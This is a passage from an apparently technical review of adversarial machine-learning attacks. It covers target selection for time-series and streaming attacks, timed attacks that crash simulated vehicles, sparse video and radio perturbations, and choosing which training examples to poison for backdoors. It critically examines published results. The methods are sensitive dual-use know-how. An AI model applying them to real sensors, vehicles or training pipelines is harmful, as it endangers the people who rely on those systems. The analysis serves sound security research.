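The attack depends on the network making mistakes, so a very accurate network leaves it with few guides. An attacker who needs only one wrong label could also submit a guide unaltered, since the network already misclassifies it. TSFool also does not keep the number of queries low, because building the automaton requires the network's output after every measurement. If the network accepts recordings of any length, a black-box attacker can get these outputs by submitting each recording cut off after each measurement in turn, which takes one query per measurement.

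### The camouflage coefficient

A small perturbation can still leave a recording looking out of place in its class. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore measure how well an altered recording x* hides among recordings of its true class i, compared with those of the class j that the network assigns:

C(x*) = (‖x* − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x* − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

Here m is the average of all recordings in a class, and d is their average distance from m. If the altered recording x* is 3 units from the centre of its true class and 5 from the centre of the wrong one, and d is 4 for both, then C = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A value below 1 means x* still fits its true class better.

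In a test with 65 volunteers and seven altered heart recordings, most volunteers matched five of the recordings to their true class and two to the wrong one. The volunteers were more decisive when comparing attacks, and in all seven cases judged that TSFool's version fitted the true class better than PGD's.

### How much of TSFool's gain comes from selection

Wang, Du and colleagues tested TSFool on ten single-channel datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. They report a success rate of 87.76%, compared with 83.53% for the most successful of nine other attacks. They also report a camouflage coefficient of 0.81 and a perturbation size of 4.63%, which is the length of the change divided by the sum of the ranges of values at each time step. Two of the other attacks made smaller changes than TSFool but took hundreds of times longer per recording.

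The comparison probably understates how well the other attacks work, because they had to alter every test recording, including those the network already mislabelled. With only two classes, changing the network's label for such a recording makes it correct. On five of the six two-class datasets, the best competing success rate equals the network's accuracy, as would happen if an attack reversed every label. When Wang, Du and colleagues ran the other attacks only on TSFool's targets, the best success rate was 84.29%, which narrows TSFool's lead to 3.5 percentage points.

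They also tested a version of TSFool that attacks every recording, pairing each with its nearest guide. Comparing the two versions shows what the choice of targets contributes, although both still use chosen guides. Their published averages are not directly comparable because those for standard TSFool exclude the highest and lowest dataset results on each measure. The table instead gives plain averages over all ten datasets.

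| Version of TSFool | Success rate | Perturbation size | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen targets | 87.8% | 5.5% | 0.88 |
| Every recording | 83.9% | 10.7% | 0.78 |

Choosing targets roughly halves the perturbation. Its effect on the success rate is less clear, because most of the difference comes from one dataset, PPOAG, where the rate fell from 87% to 61% without selection. Over the other nine datasets, the rate averages 87.9% with selection and 86.5% without. The camouflage coefficient is better without selection, so TSFool's good results on that measure don't depend on choosing targets.

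The success rates also come from few independent cases. The public code for the attack, FlaAI's *TSFool*, makes 20 altered versions per pair of guide and target by default. If the experiments used this setting, their numbers of altered recordings imply between three and 36 pairs per dataset. TSFool's 100% success rate on a separate two-channel dataset comes from 20 altered recordings, which would all be versions of a single target.

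## Choosing targets in a live data stream

An attacker who intercepts a live feed, such as a car's sensor data, sees each input once and must alter it or let it pass before the next one arrives, while an attacker with a stored collection can compare all the inputs before altering any. Mladenovic and colleagues call the live case an online attack. In their version, the attacker alters at most k of n inputs to avoid detectors that remember past inputs. The attacker must know n in advance but can set it by choosing when to be active, for example only while the car is at a particular place.

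### The secretary problem

Mathematicians have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s as the secretary problem. An employer interviews n candidates in random order, can compare only those seen so far, and must hire or reject each one immediately. The best strategy is to reject the first t candidates and then hire the first one who is better than all of them.

Suppose the best candidate comes at position j + 1, after the first t. The employer hires that person only if the best of the first j candidates was among the first t, which has probability t/j. Averaging over all positions gives:

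P(hiring the best) = (1/n) · (t/t + t/(t + 1) + … + t/(n − 1))

For large n, the probability of hiring the best candidate is approximately α · ln(1/α), where α = t/n is the share of candidates the employer watches. It peaks at α = 1/e, or about 37%, where the probability is also about 37%.

In the k-secretary problem, the employer hires up to k people and wants the highest total value. The competitive ratio compares the employer's average total, over all random orders, with the total value of the k best candidates. A ratio of 0.4 means the employer gets, on average, at least 40% of the best possible total, whatever the candidates' values. In an online attack, an input's value is the loss that its altered version would produce on the target.

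### VIRTUAL+

Mladenovic and colleagues' algorithm, VIRTUAL+, works as follows:

1. Watch the first t inputs without attacking, and keep a list of the k highest values.
2. Compare each later input with the lowest value on the list.
3. If the new input beats it, attack the input and put its value on the list in place of the lowest.
4. Stop after k attacks.

For example, suppose k = 2, t = 4 and the values arrive in the order 3, 7, 1, 5, 6, 2, 8, 4, 9, 10. After four inputs, the list contains 7 and 5. The next value, 6, is larger than 5, so the attacker strikes and the list becomes 7 and 6. The attacker lets the 2 pass and strikes at the 8, which uses up the budget before the 9 and 10 arrive. The attacker's total is 14, out of a possible 19.

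An older algorithm, VIRTUAL, strikes only if the value that drops off the list dates from the watching period. In this example it would skip the 8, because the 8 displaces the 6, which arrived after that period, and strike at the 9, for a total of 15. VIRTUAL+ has the better guarantee over long streams in random order, with a ratio of 0.427 for k = 2, compared with 1/e (about 0.368) for VIRTUAL.

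An input among the k best always beats the lowest value on the list, so VIRTUAL+ misses it only if it arrives during the watching period or after the attacker has run out of attempts. With ten inputs in random order, k = 2 and t = 4, each of the two best has a 40% chance of arriving too early and a 12.5% chance of arriving too late. The attacker therefore has a 47.5% chance of hitting each one, compared with 20% for two random attacks. VIRTUAL+ can also be too cautious, leaving the attacker with at least one unused attempt in 46% of orders.

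For k = 2 and a long stream, the ratio is at least α(3(1 − α) + 2α ln α), which peaks at 0.427 when the attacker watches the first 38.2% of the inputs. Mladenovic and colleagues also prove ratios of at least 0.457 for k = 3 and 0.4769 for k = 4, with slightly longer watching periods. These were the best proven ratios for any algorithm that switches once from watching to attacking. For k between 5 and 100, the SINGLE-REF algorithm, which compares every input with one fixed value from the watching period, has a higher ratio. More complex algorithms do much better when k is large, because VIRTUAL+ always spends more than a third of the stream watching.

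### When the attacker can only estimate the values

A black-box attacker doesn't know what loss an altered input will produce on the target. In Mladenovic and colleagues' method, the attacker uses a surrogate model to perturb each input as it arrives, calculates the surrogate's loss on the altered input, and passes that loss to the selection algorithm, VIRTUAL+. If VIRTUAL+ selects the input, the attacker sends the altered version to the target.

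Their theorem for this case assumes that an input among the true k best has at least a probability γ of also being among the k best by surrogate loss. If C is the ratio with known values and C′ the ratio with estimated ones, then:

γC ≤ C′ ≤ C

With k = 4 and γ = 0.3, for example, the guarantee falls from 0.477 to 0.143. On 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Mladenovic and colleagues found that 230 to 324 of the 1,000 best images were also in the surrogate's top 1,000. A random ranking would give about 100.

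The theorem guarantees a share of the total loss rather than of successful attacks, and it requires estimates that are independent of each other. Calculating the loss also requires the correct label. The test images came with labels, but an attacker on a live feed would have to guess them, probably by using the surrogate's label for the unaltered input.

### Results on shuffled images

Mladenovic and colleagues simulated streams by shuffling standard test sets. They drew the surrogate and the target at random from a collection of trained networks, and the attacker sent no queries to the target beyond the k attacks. Against hardened CIFAR-10 models, with FGSM and k = 10, the success rate was 31.9% with random choice and 91.5% with VIRTUAL+. The table gives success rates for k = 100.

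| Target | Attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Best k, whole stream visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | FGSM | 47.8% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, ordinary | PGD | 67.2% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | FGSM | 59.2% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | PGD | 70.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | FGSM | 66.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | PGD | 72.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
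| MNIST, hardened | FGSM | 2.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | FGSM | 32.6% | 96.5% | 100% |

Mladenovic and colleagues say the last column's images were chosen by the target's own loss, but the figures don't fit that. With ten labels, a loss above ln 10, or about 2.3, means the classifier's label is wrong. If 59% of altered CIFAR-10 images fool the target, the 100 with the highest target loss should nearly all fool it, but the column shows only 87%. The column looks more like the result of ranking the whole stream by surrogate loss.

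On that reading, having to decide on the spot hurts the attacker very little against ordinary models, by at most 2.2 percentage points in the table. The difference is small because the attacker only needs images that are vulnerable enough, and a stream of 10,000 contains many more than 100 of those. With FGSM on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, VIRTUAL+ picked only about 11% of the 100 most valuable images.

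Ranking images by their loss on the surrogate can lower the success rate far more. On ordinary MNIST models, PGD succeeded 67.2% of the time with random choice and 49.3% with VIRTUAL+. An attacker who could see the whole stream did no better, so the problem was the surrogate's loss, not the rule for when to strike. Images with a high loss on the surrogate were less likely than average to fool the target. This problem disappeared when the surrogate and the target shared a design and differed only in their weights. PGD then succeeded 90.2% of the time with random choice and 97.6% with VIRTUAL+. An attacker who is unsure of the target's design therefore risks doing worse by ranking images than by choosing them at random.

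### Why a weaker attack can be easier to rank

Against ordinary models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD beats FGSM with random selection, but FGSM does better than PGD with VIRTUAL+. PGD's surrogate loss is probably a poorer guide to which images are fragile, because PGD took 40 steps to raise the loss on one network and could exploit that network's quirks. FGSM takes a single step, so a high loss afterwards is better evidence that the image was already fragile. FGSM also needs less computation, which matters on a live feed because the attacker has to perturb every input to find out how good a target it is. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each.

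The explanation for hardened models is similar. Fewer attacks succeed against them, but the successful ones stand out by their high surrogate loss. Against ordinary models, many failed attacks also have high loss, so VIRTUAL+ can't separate them from successful ones.

Some of the successes against hardened models may be images that the target already mislabelled, since Mladenovic and colleagues' procedure does not remove them. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network mislabels about 13% of unaltered test images. In a stream of 10,000, that is about 1,300 images, which could fill much of a budget of 10 or 100.

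### Real streams are not in random order

The guarantees for VIRTUAL+ require inputs in random order, which a shuffled test set provides but a sensor does not. Suppose the values in the earlier example rise steadily from 1 to 10. After four inputs the list contains 4 and 3, and the attacker chooses the 5 and the 6, for a total of 11. If the values fall steadily from 10 to 1, the attacker never attacks.

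Activity data could easily behave this way. Suppose the classifier is easiest to fool on windows of stair climbing. If the wearer climbs stairs only during the watching period, no later window will beat those on the list. If the wearer sits through the watching period and then climbs, the attacker may use all ten attempts on the first ten windows, in less than half a minute. Attacks on ten neighbouring windows are also likely to succeed or fail together, and a run of odd labels is easier to notice than ten scattered ones.

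An attacker who has earlier recordings from the same sensor can skip the watching period by fixing a threshold in advance. For a single choice among independent inputs with known distributions, the prophet inequality shows that a well-chosen threshold guarantees at least half the expected value of the best input, whatever order the inputs arrive in. Neighbouring sensor readings are not independent, however, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

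Correlation can also help an attacker, because it makes the stream predictable. In *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022) attacked networks that give a new output at every time step, using data that included accelerometer readings, video from a car and hospital records. A recurrent network carries its hidden state forward, so altering one input also affects later outputs. At each step, their attacker uses a second network to predict the next few inputs, looks for the perturbation that does the most damage across the current and predicted inputs, and applies only the part for the current input.

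On average, this attack achieved 98% of the success of a hypothetical attacker who knew the future inputs, and 138% of the success of one who considered only the current input. When Joe and colleagues replaced the predicted inputs with random ones from past data, the attack kept 93% of its success, so most of the benefit came from accounting for the network's memory rather than from accurate prediction.

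The attacker in these experiments knows the target's internals and alters every input, so the experiments don't show how well an attacker could choose k moments to attack. They do show a problem with applying VIRTUAL+ to a recurrent network, because VIRTUAL+ treats each input's value as fixed, while the value of attacking a recurrent network at a given moment depends on earlier attacks.

Order matters in a different way when the model is still learning from the stream. Each example updates the model left by the previous ones, so the same change has different effects at different positions. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an attacker who may change K training examples. One of their attacks alters a block of early examples to teach the model the wrong rule, then alters evenly spaced later ones to reinforce it. However, their attacker knows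 the whole stream in advance and never has to choose which examples to change before seeing later ones.

### Timed attacks on agents

Researchers were choosing when to attack before VIRTUAL+, in work on reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. The attacker tries to reduce the agent's total reward, or make it crash, by altering only a few of its observations.

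Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack when the agent strongly prefers one action. If π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, they calculate:

c(s) = highest π(s, a) − lowest π(s, a)

The attacker acts whenever the difference c(s) reaches a threshold β. In the video game Pong, c(s) is small while the ball is far away and large when the agent must move its paddle to meet the ball. Across five Atari games, this method did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks. The threshold controls the number of attacks only indirectly, so the attacker can't be sure of staying within a budget of k attacks.

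A strong preference is not always a sign of danger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a car-racing simulator, Lin's method tended to attack on straight road, where the agent earns the most reward, although the car was easier to crash near a corner. Sun's attacker learns a model that predicts how the car will move. At each step it tests 200 false steering angles in this model and attacks if one of them would carry the car far enough from the centre of the road three steps later. A single attack was enough to cause a crash or loss of control, while Lin's method needed about 80 attacks in 400 steps for the same effect. The comparison is not exact, because Lin's method can't handle continuous steering and Sun and colleagues had to test it on a different agent.

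This second attacker needs someone to define what counts as danger. Sun and colleagues also trained an agent that learns for itself when to attack, using the victim's losses as its reward. It needed three attacks in the Atari games, compared with two for the predictive method and five or six for Lin's.

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, developed this idea by also giving the attacking agent its number of remaining attempts and the victim's next action as inputs. They tested it on four simulated drivers making a left turn across traffic. The drivers collided in 88% to 98% of runs, with an average of 2.0 to 3.4 attacks per run. Attacking at every step caused collisions in 79% to 100% of runs and took 17 to 23 attacks. In lighter traffic, where there are fewer cars to hit, the timed attack's collision rate fell to between 64% and 84%. Fan and colleagues did not test three attacks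 at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from timing.

Isolated attacks may not work on a complete driving system, which tracks objects over many frames and smooths out brief errors. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, attacked the camera feed of Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They had to alter 14 consecutive frames to cause an accident with a pedestrian and 48 to cause one with a vehicle. The attacker therefore has to choose when to start altering frames and how long to continue. When a small neural network selected the start and duration, the attacks caused accidents in 52.6% of runs, while random attacks caused none. The random attacks also used randomly chosen objects and durations, so the difference is not due to timing alone.

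Some later attacks still choose when to act. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on teams of agents that predicts how much value the team would lose if the attack began at each of the next 20 steps, and favours the most damaging. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) chooses the frames of a driving video that best match a description of the scene, but it works on a recorded sequence. Other attacks no longer choose individual moments. *CIVA* (2026) perturbs every frame after a starting point. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He, Yu and colleagues also perturb every step, but make each perturbation depend on the previous ones. Their attack did about 3% better than an earlier one guided by rewards.

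Unlike VIRTUAL+, the trained attackers can practise on many runs of the same task before the real attack. Mladenovic and colleagues left Lin's and Sun's methods out of their comparison for this reason. Practice lets an attacker learn when a left turn or a corner becomes dangerous, and such situations recur every day in real driving. VIRTUAL+ is more useful for a stream that the attacker has never seen, if the stream's order is close to random and the surrogate ranks inputs well.

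## Choosing which measurements within a signal to change

An attacker who has chosen an input can also choose which parts of it to alter. Researchers call an attack sparse if it changes only a few of the numbers in an input. It adds a limit m on how many may change:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ m and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of changed measurements. The attacker may instead count whole time steps in a recording with several channels, or whole frames in a video.

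There are about 227 trillion ways to choose ten time steps out of 128. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that finding the smallest set of changes that fools a classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Attackers usually settle for a greedy approximation:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every measurement.
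2. Rank the measurements by the size of their gradients and select the top few.
3. Change those measurements in the direction that raises the loss, as far as ε allows.
4. Recalculate the gradient and repeat until the label changes or the attacker has altered m measurements.

With a linear classifier, the attacker needs to rank the measurements only once, by the size of their weights. Suppose six measurements have weights of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the attacker must lower the score by 1.2. The attacker can do this by changing the first measurement alone by 0.3, the last alone by 1.2, or all six by 0.12 each. Choosing the right measurement therefore greatly reduces the change needed, but a sparse attack still needs a larger change to each measurement it alters than an attack that alters all of them.

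Greedy ranking is less reliable with a neural network because the gradient shows the effect of a small change, and sparse attacks usually make large ones. Two measurements that matter only in combination may also both rank low. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes an alternative for forecasting models, in which the attacker trains a probability distribution and samples from it to choose which series and time steps to alter. The randomness appeared to make the attack stronger and harder to detect.

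### One altered frame out of forty

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked networks that recognise actions in video. An image network processes each frame, and a recurrent network combines the results. To keep the number of altered frames low, the attack penalises the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the changes to each frame. Changing two frames by a length of 1 each gives a penalty of 2, while making a change of the same overall Euclidean length to one frame gives a penalty of √2, about 1.41.

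They also tested exact limits by altering only the first few frames of 40-frame clips from UCF101, a public collection of action videos.

| Frames altered | Videos fooled | Mean change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Changing only eight of the 40 frames succeeded as often as changing all of them, but the mean change was nearly nine times as large. Early frames are good targets because the recurrent network carries their effect forward in its hidden state. When the attack could change any frame, it put most of the change near the start and almost none in the last 20 frames. The effect fades over later frames, and in one example with eight altered frames, the network labelled the final four correctly again.

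This experiment fixed the altered frames in advance. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) measured how much an attack gains by choosing the frame. Its attack, DeepSAVA, alters one frame out of 40 by adding noise and slightly shifting the pixels. It chooses the frame with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results for frames already tried to decide which to try next.

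The attack on I3D, a network that processes the whole clip as a three-dimensional block, succeeded 47.6% of the time when it changed the first frame and 99.9% when it changed the chosen frame. Choosing the frame raised the success rate against a recurrent network only from 56.2% to 57.2%. The best frame for attacking the recurrent network was usually near the start, so the first frame was already a good choice. Mu and colleagues did not compare the chosen frame with a random one, so I3D's first frame may be an unusually poor target.

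On 100 videos, the search had the same success rates as trying every frame, and it took 16 seconds per video instead of 70. The remaining failures therefore come from the limit of one frame or from the perturbation method, rather than from the choice of frame.

A black-box attacker can rank video frames by importance without gradients. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), the attacker perturbs the whole video, then restores one frame at a time to its original state. If the target model's probability for the wrong label barely falls, the attacker can leave that frame unperturbed.

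### Radio signals and the measurements a receiver keeps

A radio transmitter encodes data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a wave. The scheme it uses is called its modulation. A receiver that handles several schemes may use a classifier to identify the modulation before decoding the data. The classifier's input is a series of in-phase and quadrature (I/Q) measurements, each a pair of readings that together give the wave's strength and phase at one instant.

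Some receivers keep only part of the series to save computing time. A uniform subsampler keeps evenly spaced pairs, such as every second one. A learned subsampler applies the greedy method for the defender. It sets each pair to zero in turn and measures how well a trained network still identifies the modulation. The pair whose zeroing lowers accuracy most ranks first. The subsampler then removes that pair from all the training data, retrains the network and repeats the process to find the next most important pair.

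*Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling* (Yi and El Gamal, 2021) and *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor* (Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) test attacks on receivers that subsample a signal before classifying its modulation. Both use simulated signals of 128 pairs with ten types of modulation. The attacker knows the classifier's design and training data, and uses versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack whose perturbations have no more power than the background noise. The attacker either knows which subsampler the receiver uses or has to guess.

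Jameel and colleagues call the second case an attack on both the classifier and the subsampler, but the subsampler they describe keeps the same positions in every signal, so the attacker can't change which pairs it keeps. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing those positions and putting the whole perturbation there.

| Study | Pairs kept | No attack | Attacker guesses the subsampler | Attacker knows the subsampler |
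|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and El Gamal | 64, uniform | 59.3% | 52.1% | 34.9% |
| Yi and El Gamal | 32, uniform | 52.3% | 49.3% | 35.0% |
| Yi and El Gamal | 16, uniform | 45.2% | 44.0% | 29.2% |
| Jameel and colleagues | 64, learned | 94.2% | 91.1% | 88.4% |
| Jameel and colleagues | All 128 | 98.4% | No subsampler | 91.3% |

The table gives the classifier's accuracy. The 2021 figures are low because they include signals barely distinguishable from noise, while the 2024 figures are for signals about 40 times as powerful as the noise.

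Hiding the choice of subsampler from the attacker restores much of the lost accuracy. With 64 uniform pairs, an attacker who knows the subsampler lowers accuracy by 24.4 percentage points, and hiding the choice recovers 17.2 of those points. With 16 pairs, the attacker lowers accuracy by 16 points, and hiding the choice recovers 14.8. An attacker who guesses wrong wastes every change made to a pair the receiver discards, which happens more often when the receiver keeps fewer pairs. Two random selections of 64 pairs out of 128 share half their pairs on average, while two random selections of 16 share only an eighth.

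These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of secrecy. Yi and El Gamal's average covers only perturbations built for the other four subsamplers, so their attacker always guesses wrong. An attacker who picked one of the five at random would be right a fifth of the time, which would lower the 52.1% to about 48.7%. A perturbation built against all five at once might do more damage, but neither study tested one.

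In Jameel and colleagues' tests, a receiver that kept every pair was at least as accurate under attack as one that discarded half, although they conclude that subsampling itself makes the classifier more robust. The attack lowered accuracy by 7.1 points without subsampling. With it, the attack lowered accuracy by 3.1 points when the attacker had to guess the subsampler and 5.8 when the attacker knew it, but discarding half the pairs had already lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. On these figures, the case for subsampling is that it saves computing time. Similarly, Yi and El Gamal's 16-pair classifier loses little accuracy to a guessing attacker but is less accurate than the 64-pair classifier under the same attack.

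The two studies found different subsamplers to be best. In the 2021 study, the uniform subsampler generally did best. In the 2024 study, a learned one lost the least accuracy and the uniform one lost the most when the attacker knew which subsampler was in use. Both studies recommend switching between subsamplers, and Jameel and colleagues suggest switching at random and telling the receiver which one is in use over a secure channel.

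### One perturbation across overlapping windows

A classifier that monitors a continuous signal often reads overlapping windows, so one altered measurement can appear in many inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classifier used to align crystal collimators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, but each works only within a narrow range of angles.

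Operators rotate the crystal to find the correct angle while two monitors record radiation from lost particles. The measurements are grouped into overlapping windows, each of which drops the oldest measurement from the previous window and adds a new one. The classifier labels each window "channeling" if the crystal is aligned, "partial well" if it is at an angle that produces a weaker effect, or "no channeling".

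Fink and colleagues optimised a single perturbation against windows 190 to 205 of one recording, changing each measurement by at most about 0.12 standard deviations. The classifier's output shifted smoothly from "channeling" to "partial well" across these windows and stayed almost the same elsewhere. An operator would therefore see a steady wrong reading, which is harder to dismiss than an isolated error.

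The paper presents this as a proof of concept. It covers one recording, with target windows specified in advance, and reports no success rate. The purpose was to test how realistic noise affects the classifier. Missing the right angle would probably lead to an unnecessary repeat of the scan.

Changing one measurement also slightly shifts all the others in its window, because the classifier's software rescales each window to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attacks that ignore this can look far stronger than they are. When Fink and colleagues altered the rescaled windows directly, only 9.5% of test windows resisted the attack, according to the attack software. Checking the results against the real processing steps and noise limits raised the figure to 76.7%. When the attack took the processing into account, 79.4% of windows resisted it, and further training on altered windows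 raised this to 86.2%.

### Altering the whole signal

Choosing which measurements to change is not always practical, since the attacker may not know when the receiver will start recording. Two methods avoid this problem by altering the whole signal.

Berian, Staab and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification*, consider a transmitter, Alice, who wants her intended receiver, Bob, to identify her modulation but wants an eavesdropper, Eve, to get it wrong. Alice passes her signal through a filter that replaces each measurement with a weighted sum of several neighbouring ones. A filter with only two weights, 1 and c, turns a signal s into r:

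r[n] = s[n] + c · s[n − 1]

Bob knows c, so he can work backwards:

s[n] = r[n] − c · s[n − 1]

If noise adds an error e to one received measurement, Bob's next result is off by −ce and the one after that by c²e. The error shrinks toward zero if c is between −1 and 1. If c is 2, the error doubles at every step and soon becomes larger than the signal.

Alice therefore needs a filter with a stable inverse. In simulations with five weights, the filter that fooled Eve best had no stable inverse, so Bob's accuracy also fell. A simple rule that guarantees stability left so much of the original signal intact that Eve could still classify it fairly well. A less restrictive rule made Eve much less accurate and still let Bob recover the signal.

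Adding a perturbation would use some of Alice's limited transmission power, and Bob would have to subtract it at exactly the right time and strength. The filter only moves power between frequencies. However, Alice designed it against Eve's exact classifier, and in the simulations Eve did not retrain on filtered signals.

In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) designed a single perturbation that an attacker can play on a loop and add to any input. They shifted it by a random amount at each training step so that it would work wherever in the loop a recording began. They also penalised the perturbation for using frequencies that were weak or absent in the original signals, which kept most of it at low frequencies.

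The attack was tested on one-second recordings of spoken commands and on electrical signals from household devices. With a tenth of the signal's power, it fooled the speech classifier 30% to 37% of the time, whatever the starting point. A version trained without random shifts succeeded 35% of the time when aligned with the recording but less than 15% of the time otherwise.

The low frequencies help the perturbation survive a low-pass filter, which removes fast variations. Coda and colleagues compared it with other attacks, adjusting the strength of each so that their success rates were similar before heavy filtering. On speech, the perturbation succeeded at least 32% of the time at every filter setting, while other attacks fell from 40% to below 20% under heavy filtering. On the device signals, its success rate averaged 82%, while that of FGSM fell from 70% to below 40%. They added the perturbation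 digitally and did not test it over the air.

### Why sparse changes are easier to see in a signal

Changing one measurement in a signal can produce an obvious spike when the signal is plotted, whereas one changed pixel in a photograph may go unnoticed. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one measurement to changing a whole row or column of pixels. Sparse attacks make the problem worse because they need larger changes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) notes that even in images, very sparse attacks usually make changes large enough to detect. Croce and Hein's attack limits the change to each pixel and alters only areas that already vary a lot. An attacker could try the same with a wearable by altering measurements taken during vigorous movement instead of rest.

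Gu and colleagues concentrate the perturbation without making it fully sparse. For each class, they find the shapelet, a short segment whose shape best separates that class from the others. They put most of the perturbation there and a tenth as much on the rest of the recording, then remove the perturbation's slow variations. The attack was about as successful as earlier ones, with a perturbation about 17.4% smaller in Euclidean length.

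It is unclear how much of that reduction comes from choosing the segment, because the attack also uses a different loss. A small perturbation of a given Euclidean length can't raise the loss more when confined to one segment than when spread optimally over the whole recording. A shapelet also shows where the classes differ in the data, which may not be where the network is most sensitive. An attacker with access to the gradient could use it to rank segments by sensitivity instead.

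Gu and colleagues argue that slow oscillations in a perturbation visibly shift the whole curve, while fast ones look like noise. Removing the slow oscillations may therefore make the perturbation harder for a person to see, but it may also make it easier to erase, because a low-pass filter removes fast oscillations.

People may sometimes notice fast changes more easily than gradual ones. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) shows that an ordinary attack can leave square steps in a heart recording, which a physician would probably recognise as artificial, and uses smoothing to remove them. In *ECGadv* (2019), most online participants judged perturbations designed to be smooth less noticeable than those designed to have a small Euclidean length. Smoothness conflicts with sparsity, because a gradual change has to extend over neighbouring measurements.

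A defender can also use software to look for altered measurements. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for models that forecast quantities such as electricity use. The detector splits a recording into odd-numbered and even-numbered measurements, makes a forecast from each half and raises an alarm if the two forecasts differ too much. Perturbations built for the full recording often fail on half of it, for much the same reason that a hidden subsampler protects a radio receiver.

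## Choosing which training examples to poison and relabel

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses which training examples to poison, rather than which inputs to give the trained model. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes each example's label to the target label, which is the one the trigger should produce, so any example from another class can be used. An attacker who must keep the labels correct usually has fewer candidates and needs different selection rules.

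### From poisoned data to a triggered model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, divide a backdoor attack into five steps. The attacker designs a trigger, selects examples, and poisons them. A user then trains a model on the data, and the attacker adds the trigger to new inputs. Most research on backdoors concerns the design of the trigger and how to add it to an example. Two triggers recur in work on which examples to select. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image. Blended mixes the image x with a faint second image q:

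x′ = 0.15 · q + 0.85 · x

A pixel with a brightness of 100 becomes 115 if the corresponding pixel in q has a brightness of 200. Images of a ship, a frog and a truck that are all labeled "airplane" have little in common except the trigger, so the model learns to rely on it.

Xia and colleagues tested whether all poisoned examples contribute equally to the attack. They counted forgetting events, which occur when the model gives a poisoned example the target label at one check during training and a different label at the next. A model that labels an example right, wrong, right, right, wrong and right over six checks has forgotten it twice.

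Xia and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with 2,500 examples. The model never forgot 66.1% of them, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. Removing poisoned examples at random lowered the attack's success rate from the start, but removing the least forgotten ones first had almost no effect until 40% were gone.

A random choice therefore uses much of the budget on examples that add little. These examples still have some effect, because the success rate began to fall between 40% and 60% removal, when Xia and colleagues were still removing only examples that the model had never forgotten. The examples seem to be partly interchangeable, so the attacker needs some of them but not all.

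### Filtering and updating

The simplest way to use forgetting events is to poison more examples than necessary, train once and keep the examples that the model forgets most often. Poisoning only a few extra examples leaves most of the dataset untested, but poisoning many makes the trigger so easy to learn that the differences between examples disappear. Xia and colleagues found that enlarging the poisoned set added examples that the model never forgot, but hardly any that it forgot more than once.

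Their filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS) keeps the poisoned set small and changes its members:

1. Pick k examples at random, add the trigger and relabel them. These form the pool.
2. Train a surrogate from scratch on the clean data and the pool, and count each poisoned example's forgetting events.
3. Drop the half of the pool with the fewest events.
4. Refill the pool at random from all the candidates.
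5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attacker has done them ten times, and use the final pool.

The success rate depends on the share of the pool dropped in step 3. With 500 poisoned examples, dropping half the pool each time gave a success rate of 92.1%, while dropping a tenth gave 90.9% because the pool changed too slowly. Dropping the whole pool each time is equivalent to choosing at random, and gave 87.6%.

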